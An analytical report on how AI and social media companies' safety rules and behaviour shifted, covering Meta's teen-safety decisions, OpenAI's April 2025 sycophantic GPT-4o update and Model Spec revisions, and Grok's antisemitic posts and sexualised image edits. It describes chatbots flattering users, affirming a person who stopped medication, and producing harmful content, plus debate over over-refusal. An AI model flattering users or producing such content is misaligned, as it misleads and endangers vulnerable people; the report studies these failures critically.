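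In September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that creators banned under YouTube's old rules on elections and Covid-19 could apply to return. It also said that Biden administration officials had pressed it to remove videos that broke no rules. If that is true, political pressure helped tighten moderation under Biden and may have helped loosen it under the next administration, so the stricter rules were not necessarily a neutral baseline.

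### Teen safety on Instagram

The best evidence that a social media company knowingly put growth before safety comes from Meta's handling of teenagers' Instagram accounts. A legal brief made public in November 2025, in a case brought by school districts and others, quotes internal Meta documents. According to TIME's report on the brief, Meta researchers recommended in 2019 that the company make teenagers' accounts private by default, which would have protected them from unwanted contact by adults. In 2020 the growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million active teenage users a year as a result. Several other departments, including legal and policy, supported the change, but Meta did not make it that year. It made new accounts for under-16s private by default in 2021 and extended the protection to all teenagers in 2024.

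The brief gives a similar account of an experiment that hid the number of likes on posts. Staff found that users were less likely to feel worse about themselves, but that the change hurt business measures, including advertising revenue. Meta made hiding likes an option instead of the default. In an earlier case, state lawyers alleged that Zuckerberg had vetoed a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and that he had said people wanted them and he had seen no data suggesting harm.

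Meta said the plaintiffs had relied on "cherry-picked quotes" and that it had spent more than a decade making changes to protect teenagers. The growth estimate in the files also does not prove that managers delayed private accounts to protect growth, since they may have had other objections. But it does show that people at the company knew the measure's expected effect on growth before the company delayed it, which fits deliberate choice much better than drift. The delay also did harm without any rule being loosened, so a count of loosened policies would have missed this case too.

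Similar allegations went to trial in August 2026, in a case that 29 states had brought against Meta in 2023. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, defended the company's child safety record in his testimony (Education Week, 2026). About a week after the trial began, Meta settled with nearly every state. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the agreement with the 29 states, so the trial ended without a verdict on the allegations.

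The settlement described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) will limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from Meta's apps between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. Meta must also hide like counts from them, block cosmetic surgery filters, accept an independent auditor and make no deceptive statements about its safety features. Two of these measures closely resemble ideas that, according to the plaintiffs, staff had proposed years before.

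The payment could reach about $18 billion over ten years. Spread evenly, this would be roughly 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. That is a modest penalty for an "amoral calculator", though Meta still faces suits from school districts and individuals. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. Meta (2026) argued that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". If YouTube and TikTok join, Meta's own daily limit will fall to one hour.

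Anthropic made the same argument about competition when discussing its pause, but Meta agreed to go first on most of the measures. Others doubt that the rules go far enough. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states in trial over teen*, quote Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial. He objected that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm", and compared the time limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day.

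### How far the comparison applies to AI products

AI companies face many of the same temptations. Facebook's experience with comments and angry-face reactions is probably the most useful precedent, because the company changed a formula to improve people's conversations and got a result it had not intended.

The largest difference between social media companies and chatbot developers is that a chatbot's developer also produces the content. When Facebook removes a post, it silences someone, which is why Meta and YouTube gave so much weight to free expression in their decisions. A chatbot that refuses to write an insult doesn't silence anyone in the same way, although it may still deny an adult useful information or help with lawful writing. The developer also can't as easily blame other people for what appears on the screen, and families suing OpenAI have complained about what ChatGPT itself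 wrote. Meta is in both positions because it runs social networks and has also written rules for its own chatbots.

A language model is more likely than a set of moderation rules to drift unnoticed, because retraining it for one purpose can change its behaviour elsewhere. Models trained to be warmer, for example, made more factual errors. Moderators who stop removing one kind of insult do not usually become worse at recognising drug sales. The prominent social media cases mostly involved deliberate decisions, but AI companies' failures may not follow the same pattern.

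Outsiders also have different evidence about chatbots than about social media. Researchers could count abuse on Facebook and X because the posts were public, at least until X cut off the data access Hickey's team was using. Conversations with chatbots are private, so only the company can estimate how often they go wrong. But a researcher who still has access to an old model can give it and its successor the same prompts, while nobody can rerun Facebook's 2018 feed with the same users.

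## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This is probably the best-documented case of a chatbot becoming less safe through a routine update. OpenAI published two accounts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one that also described its release process. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs.

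### Signs of trouble in March

In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this was how the new behaviour "got on our radar".

That month OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also published research on users' emotional well-being, including a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may have used it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to three employees, some colleagues found the study too small and poorly designed. The safety researchers considered suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions, but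 they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later.

The product team had much better data on how often people came back. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said OpenAI began tracking this in early 2023, when some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week was an important engagement metric. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended it by saying that people return to a chatbot they find useful. That is often true, but people may also return to a chatbot that praises them, and the metric does not distinguish between these reasons.

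### How the update came to flatter

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each using a slightly different method to improve the model's science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They chose the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in A/B tests. Staff came to call the most successful version HH.

According to OpenAI, the update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that several may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together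 weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A variation on the invented medicine example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the candid reply scores 0.10 more than the flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.04. With the same penalty as before (β = 0.1), any one change raises the share of flattering replies from 27% to 35%. All three together put the candid reply 0.02 behind, and the share rises to 55%. Engineers who tested each change alone would see only the smaller increase, and only if they measured flattery.

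It is unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. OpenAI's first account describes learning from this data as part of how the company normally shapes its models, but its longer account says that the April update introduced it as an additional signal. Willison, a software developer, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on the data before, since the company had been collecting it for years. If earlier updates did use some of the data, this could help explain why they also flattered users.

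OpenAI staff also mentioned other causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory feature could make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did.

### The warning and the decision to launch

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH before the full release and thought something was wrong. OpenAI admits this, but its employees described the warning to the Times in more detail.

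| | OpenAI's published account | What employees told the Times |
|---|---|---|
| The A/B test | The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return daily (four employees) |
| The testers' objection | Some testers felt that the behaviour was "slightly off", and some worried about tone and style | HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users (a member of the team) |
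| Talk of sycophancy before launch | Staff had discussed the risk for a while, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | The team set up a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss the problem (three employees) |

The difference in the last row affects how harshly to judge the managers. Overruling a complaint about odd tone would mean dismissing a matter of taste, which is less serious than dismissing a warning, in a discussion of sycophancy they had read, that HH broke the Model Spec's rule against flattery. Both accounts could be accurate, because the team may have discussed the problem on Slack without including it in the formal test results. That would be a case of structural secrecy. But the Times does not establish who read the channel, and Georgetown Law lists the approval process and who was accountable for it among its open questions.

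OpenAI says the update had good test results, and it had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the judgment of people who had tried the model.

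The A/B result was poor evidence against the testers' objection, although the managers had some reason to trust it. A company that let any tester's unease block a release would release very little, and the users in the trial had no stake in the argument. But if HH flattered people, those users would probably like it, so a good result is what we would expect if the testers were right. The managers needed evidence on whether HH was honest with people.

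The decision resembles the argument on the night before the Challenger launch, when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify a danger he could only describe. OpenAI's testers likewise had an impression that conflicted with a measurement, and both times the side without numbers had to prove its case. But OpenAI could withdraw a bad update, so launching on uncertain evidence was more defensible than it was for a shuttle.

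### Why there was no test for sycophancy

A launch-blocking test for flattery could have given the testers a score to cite. OpenAI had extensive tests for other parts of the Model Spec, including privacy, forbidden content and which instructions a model should obey when they conflict, but none for flattery. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company says its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked.

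In effect, OpenAI treated flattery as a personality flaw, to be judged by people with good taste. The company expected this update to be "fairly subtle". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators searched real conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

The risk was already known. A researcher had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Some experts told the Times they were astounded that OpenAI had no such test. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had been working on one and that the failure made the work urgent.

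Anthropic's test would have been only a partial substitute, though. It measured how far a model changed its answers on subjects such as politics and philosophy to match a user's stated views. A model could do well on that and still praise every business plan. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asks what such tests would have shown. OpenAI would also have had to give a poor score more weight than a good A/B result, which it had not yet decided to do.

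### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". It told a reporter from Fortune (2025) that some ideas for an outline were "absolutely pivotal". The reporter enjoyed this at first, then wondered whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate.

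Some replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Users chose which conversations to publish, so these examples don't show how often such replies occurred. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare fault could reach many of them.

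OpenAI monitored complaints and its internal data for two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday, while the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room in San Francisco. They found that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. On Tuesday afternoon Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users", as Fortune reported, and that paying users should follow soon.

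This quick response depended on the fault being obvious. HH praised almost anything, so users noticed within a weekend what OpenAI's offline tests had missed. A model that had become only slightly more flattering might have drawn few complaints.

### The return to version GG

OpenAI's longer account describes the restored model as an earlier version with "more balanced responses". The Times identifies it as GG, which OpenAI had released in late March. GG was more balanced than HH, but Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to the Times, GG was one of them. OpenAI did not restore an older version because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

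OpenAI corrected the flattering update by restoring an earlier version that its own chief executive considered too flattering, so the baseline had already moved before April. The April update (HH) was so much worse that the restored version (GG) looked healthy beside it, and some later accounts accept that comparison. For instance, *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on faults in AI models, attributes the problem to the April update and describes GPT-4o as "not pathologically sycophantic" before it. Comparing GG with the Model Spec, or with a version from before the recent updates, might have led to a different diagnosis.

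Restoring GG was still a sensible first step. In an emergency, engineers usually go back to the last version they know how to run, and an older one might have brought back other faults. That does not explain why GG remained the default after the emergency ended. OpenAI was working on fixes, but it did not replace GPT-4o as the default model until August. If staff knew that GG flattered people but kept it for its coding ability, they were accepting that fault in return for a better product.

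The size of that fault is hard to determine. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that OpenAI had not provided a dated copy of the later GPT-4o. The most recent fixed copy was from November 2024, before both GG and HH, so outsiders have Altman's remark and users' recollections but no direct measurement of how far GG had moved.

HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot have caused most of the harm that people have since linked to ChatGPT's flattery. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and it describes users who spent many hours a day with an agreeable chatbot throughout that spring and summer. We cannot tell from individual cases how many of these people would have become ill anyway, but the cases suggest that an investigation confined to HH would miss much of the problem.

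### GPT-5 and the return of a warmer ChatGPT

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It flattered people less and was more likely to challenge delusions. According to company figures in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, sycophantic replies in a targeted test fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to less than 6%. In early measurements from real use, such replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. A team that included Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

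Many users were angry. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) reports complaints of "psychological paternalism" and "the lobotomization of GPT-4o". OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but restored the older model within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

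Not all of these users wanted flattery. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit complaint from a writer who praised GPT-4o's sharp criticism of fiction and said that GPT-5 had pretended to read a story. Opinion on sycophancy itself was divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), another study of Reddit, found that about 10% of discussions welcomed it or related behaviour, and slightly fewer expressed serious concern.

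On 14 October, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that he promised a version with a personality "more like what people liked about 4o", which would act like a friend only if the user wanted that. He also announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations.

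That month, Turley sent employees an announcement headed "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the Times that he had described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The Times gives no exact date for the announcement, so it may have come before or after Altman's post. Either way, OpenAI was planning a warmer ChatGPT while its product chief was worried about losing users.

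In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that his memo called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. These signals included one-click feedback, the kind of data that had contributed to the flattery in April. The article adds that training on such feedback had greatly increased daily use, and that Altman now believed the company had dealt with the worst of its effects. He also wanted OpenAI at the top of the LM Arena leaderboard, according to *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann). LM Arena ranks models by which of two replies users prefer, so it can reward flattery, like an A/B test.

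OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 because, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because the company had restored it only for paying customers and most people use ChatGPT free. OpenAI also said that users' affection for GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the warmth.

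A model can be friendlier without flattering users more, although Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can also make it more flattering. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants wanted to use GPT-5.2 more often than GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points, but they did not want a version more sycophantic than the baseline. This suggests that OpenAI could attract users without making its model flatter them more. But according to the same paper, companies may already have set flattery at the level users prefer, and Cheng and colleagues found that people can prefer replies that make them less willing to repair a relationship.

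### Which explanation fits

Drift fits the months before April best. Successive updates made ChatGPT more flattering, the release process had no test that would have caught this, and people judged HH against GG. The public evidence for drift is the direction of the updates and the missing test. Nobody has published records showing that staff repeatedly measured the flattery and accepted a little more each time, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring damage.

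The launch of HH was less like drift, because specialists noticed the problem and managers considered their objection but deliberately chose to trust user data instead. Whether the managers also knowingly accepted a risk depends on what they understood. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was describing concerns that began in 2020, when emotionally vulnerable people became dependent on Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. Her account shows that the company knew of the general danger, but it doesn't show that the people who approved HH expected it to hurt anybody.

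Georgetown Law also points to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff and testing time over the previous year. These cuts could have weakened the company's tests, but they do not explain the decision to launch, since the behaviour team had already found the problem.

OpenAI's response is the best evidence that it learned from the episode. It reversed the update within days, admitted its mistake in unusual detail, promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, and released a less flattering model in August. It would probably not have done all this if it had come to regard flattery as normal.

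By October, however, OpenAI's managers knew that user approval and daily use could both rise while a model became less safe. They still set a target for daily use and then asked for more training on user signals. They may have been right that better tests now made this safe, in which case they were applying what they had learned. A 5% growth target is also ordinary for a business and does not require flattery. But they made these choices under commercial pressure, after seeing what could go wrong. The strongest evidence that OpenAI had learned from April would be a refusal to release a version because it was too sycophantic, even though users loved it in an A/B test.

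## Changes to the written rules for chatbots

OpenAI's rule against flattery stayed the same while ChatGPT's behaviour changed. Companies also rewrite their content rules, which set out what a model may and may not say or make. Readers can compare the old wording with the new when both versions are public. OpenAI has published successive versions of its Model Spec since May 2024. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, publishes some of the instructions it gives its chatbot, Grok. Meta kept its chatbot rules private until the news agency Reuters obtained them.

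### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

OpenAI wrote its earliest published guidelines for the people who prepared ChatGPT's training examples. The guidelines were dated July 2022, and Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI updated them that December based on lessons from ChatGPT's launch. If a user requested "inappropriate content", the example reply had to be a refusal such as "I can't answer that". This included content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts of self-harm.

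In May 2024 OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the first *Model Spec* (2024), which contained rules that developers and users could not override and defaults that they could. One rule was that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". By default, in conversations about mental health, the model should let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them details of crisis services, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". In OpenAI's examples, the model was to decline a request for suicide methods and point the person to help, but it was not to change the subject when somebody admitted to suicidal thoughts.

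In the February 2025 version, OpenAI kept the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm but moved it to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". It also expanded its guidance on comforting people and strengthened "should not" to "should never change or quit the conversation".

OpenAI widened the ban in October 2025. Its *Model Spec* (2025) also tells the model not to encourage delusions or mania, and to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent as carefully as to explicit ones. A new section discourages replies that could isolate people or make them rely on the chatbot emotionally. OpenAI kept the instruction never to quit the conversation.

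### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that they amended their complaint on 22 October and made the history of these rules central to the case. They now accuse the company of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could increase the damages, according to *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025).

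The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI removed a protection in two steps. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm until May 2024, when, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told it to keep such conversations going. In February 2025, the complaint says, the company took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. The lawyers allege that OpenAI did this to keep people using the product, and that it gave the model contradictory instructions to stay in the conversation whatever happened but not encourage self-harm.

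The 2022 wording doesn't support the first claim as the lawyers put it. The guideline dealt with requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a teenager who writes that he feels hopeless hasn't requested such content. But "depicts" is broad enough that it could cover a short story or a case history, so OpenAI did narrow the ban when it dropped the word in 2024. At the same time it added "enable", which more clearly covers instructions that contain no encouragement.

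OpenAI's Model Spec kept its ban on self-harm in February 2025, as Ostrovsky confirms, although the lawyers are right that self-harm was missing from the disallowed list. The 2024 text had put the ban in a section on dangerous information, next to the rule on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz suggested at the time, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, that these should be two separate rules, and the new version separated them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also by Mowshowitz, lists "Do not encourage self-harm" among that version's rules, and the lawyers acknowledge elsewhere in the complaint that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests".

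The new section can require the model to refuse a request, though its heading sounds weaker than "disallowed content". In the October 2025 version, the section bans helping with crimes, and OpenAI's example is a refusal to help somebody build a bomb.

On paper, the ban on enabling self-harm and the instruction to stay in the conversation did not contradict each other. In 2024 the ban was a rule and the instruction was only a default, so the ban took priority. By October 2025 the ban had "root" authority, the highest level, while the advice on mental health conversations had the much lower "user" level. Still, a model that learned in training to keep distressed people talking could go on doing so when it should stop.

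The lawyers' argument about what OpenAI left out is stronger. They say a reasonable system would have recognised the accumulated evidence of danger, alerted somebody and ended the discussion. The published rules called for the model to offer crisis resources, but included no further step for a person who ignored those resources and returned to the subject every day.

OpenAI published the Model Spec in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, but this timing does not establish when the model's training changed, or whether it changed at all. OpenAI stated in the May text that it had not yet used the Model Spec in training in that form, although it had based parts of the Model Spec on documents it did use.

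The complaint also links the February revision to a rise in Adam's use of ChatGPT, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. The rise is consistent with the allegation, but also with a worsening illness or with the increasingly flattering updates that OpenAI released that spring. If the case proceeds, the family's lawyers may obtain some of the training records and internal messages that could help distinguish these explanations. The published texts contain no evidence that OpenAI chose the new wording to increase use.

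### Whether a chatbot should refuse to talk about suicide

OpenAI could have had a clinical reason for abandoning flat refusals. Clinicians routinely ask patients about suicidal thoughts. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and found none in which asking significantly increased such thoughts. Someone who confides in a chatbot and is told "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and be less willing to tell a person.

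OpenAI later asked clinicians to help revise ChatGPT's replies. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, published by Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that more than 170 of them contributed guidance and that they reviewed over 1,800 responses. Experts found 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians belonged to OpenAI's own network, so their work is not an independent endorsement, but it suggests that they were improving supportive replies rather than asking for a return to refusals.

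The research on asking about suicide supports only part of the rule. In those studies, a researcher or clinician asked the questions, usually with a plan for what to do if the answer was alarming. That is very different from a chatbot talking to a teenager for hours every night with nobody else involved. The evidence is consistent with a rule that lets a model discuss suicidal feelings but requires it to bring in another person, or to stop, when the danger persists.

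Meta took nearly the opposite approach for teenagers. In August 2025, it said it would train its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert help instead of discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with them. A company can therefore present either more conversation or less as the safer choice, so anyone counting looser and tighter rules has to decide which change counts as loosening.

OpenAI published a blog post on the day of the first complaint. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in the post that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse", and listed safeguards it hoped to improve. It also admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

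In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safety measures, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, the model was following one part of its written rules. The count also fits the lawyers' better argument, because the rules still provided only for another referral after dozens had failed.

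No trial has tested these claims. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate Raine v. OpenAI with similar cases, over the objections of one plaintiffs' lawyer. His order covers how the courts will manage the cases and does not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. In June, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) still listed Raine among the coordinated cases.

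### Adult content in ChatGPT

OpenAI barred developers from using its models for erotica in 2021, after its experience with Replika. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI at the time, later described another cause in the New York Times. Players of a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's technology had been using it for sexual fantasies, some violent or involving children, and the model itself sometimes introduced such themes.

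OpenAI's Model Spec has gradually loosened since 2024. Two versions contain the same example, in which a user requests a steamy story about a couple on a train. In May 2024 OpenAI wanted the model to refuse, but by October 2025 it wanted the model to write a romantic story without explicit detail. The rule also changed, from barring anything unsuitable for a professional setting to allowing erotica and gore in artistic, scientific and some other contexts.

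Few people would call the tamer train story dangerous, and this part of the change looks like a fix for over-refusal. OpenAI wrote in a comment beside the rule that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after it published the first version. It said it was exploring how to allow erotica "in age-appropriate contexts" while still forbidding sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

Altman's promise in October 2025 went further and would have let verified adults have erotic conversations from that December. He presented it as part of treating adults like adults. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI published 13 days later still barred erotica in ordinary conversations, but it put the ban at the "system" level. OpenAI can override rules at that level with its own standing instructions, so it could have lifted the ban for some users without changing the Model Spec.

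OpenAI first postponed the December launch to early 2026. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company's own well-being advisers had opposed the plan, and that its age-estimation software had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, which would have given them access. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), which summarise the main revisions of the Model Spec up to August, mention no relaxation of the rule on erotica.

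Drift explains little of this. Altman announced the change publicly, at a time when OpenAI was worried about losing users. But commercial pressure did not decide the outcome, because the company gave up a feature that many customers wanted. It may have learned from its advisers and the failures of its age checks, or decided that the lawsuits made the risk too expensive.

### Meta's internal standards

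On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The standards allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to write statements that demean people because of their race, and false claims about public figures as long as they carried a disclaimer that they were untrue.

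According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved these standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

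It is hard to see how so many departments could approve such an error. Each reviewer may have been reassured by the earlier signatures, as happened in the reviews at NASA. A lawyer who receives 200 pages may check the parts on defamation and assume that a child safety specialist has read the rest. This is a guess, because Reuters did not establish who had read the passages in question.

The Wall Street Journal had offered a different explanation in April. Citing people familiar with the decisions, it reported that Mark Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen guardrails to make the chatbots more engaging, and that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. If the sources were right, Meta made the exemption deliberately, and the passages about children may have been a consequence that its leaders didn't intend.

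The passages are clear evidence of a bad standard, but they do not by themselves show that the standard eroded. Reuters published only one version of the document, and without an earlier one, nobody outside Meta can say whether the passages replaced a stricter rule or had been there from the start.

Meta added more restrictions after it deleted the passages. Two weeks later, along with the changes on self-harm, it announced that its chatbots would avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. A spokeswoman acknowledged that the earlier approach had been a mistake. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version.

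### Grok's instructions and image editing

At xAI, a few words in a system prompt quickly changed Grok's public replies. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The company said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review them.

Musk complained that Grok repeated what he considered the biases of the mainstream media. In early July xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted the instruction and the posts. It later apologised and blamed a separate update that had exposed Grok to outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of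 offending people.

The company clearly meant to make Grok less cautious, but there is no reason to think it wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The episode resembles Facebook's 2018 feed change more than the O-ring case, because managers made one deliberate change and got a much worse result than they intended.

Around the new year of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI's acceptable use policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

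xAI had also given Grok instructions that worked against this policy. Ars Technica reported that its published safety guidelines told the model to "assume good intent" when users wanted images of young women. OpenAI's 2024 text similarly told its models to assume the best intentions. That is a reasonable way to reduce over-refusal when somebody wants to know how insider trading laws work. It is a poor one for editing a photograph, because the woman in it has not agreed to anything, whatever the user intends.

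On 9 January xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying customers. Five days later, while regulators in several countries were investigating, the company said it had blocked all users on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tried Grok afterwards still got sexualised images in most of their first attempts, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

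### Tighter rules for teenagers and on violence

Over the same period, several companies restricted what minors could do. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, went furthest by removing open-ended chat for users under 18 rather than only restricting its content. In October 2025 it announced that the ban would take effect by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. The company was facing lawsuits from families, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old. It cited questions from regulators about how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company said minors were less than a tenth of its users, so it had less to lose than an app that depended on them.

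In December 2025, OpenAI added a section on users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. The model should refuse romantic or violent role-play with these users, refuse any request to help conceal harm, and encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. OpenAI says the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) links the new rules to growing public pressure over young people's use of chatbots.

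A separate teen version of ChatGPT followed on 18 August 2026. OpenAI gives it to anyone who states their age as 13 to 17 and to anyone its software estimates to be under 18. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes tighter limits on violence, eating disorders and sexual content, among other subjects. The teen version also must not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user.

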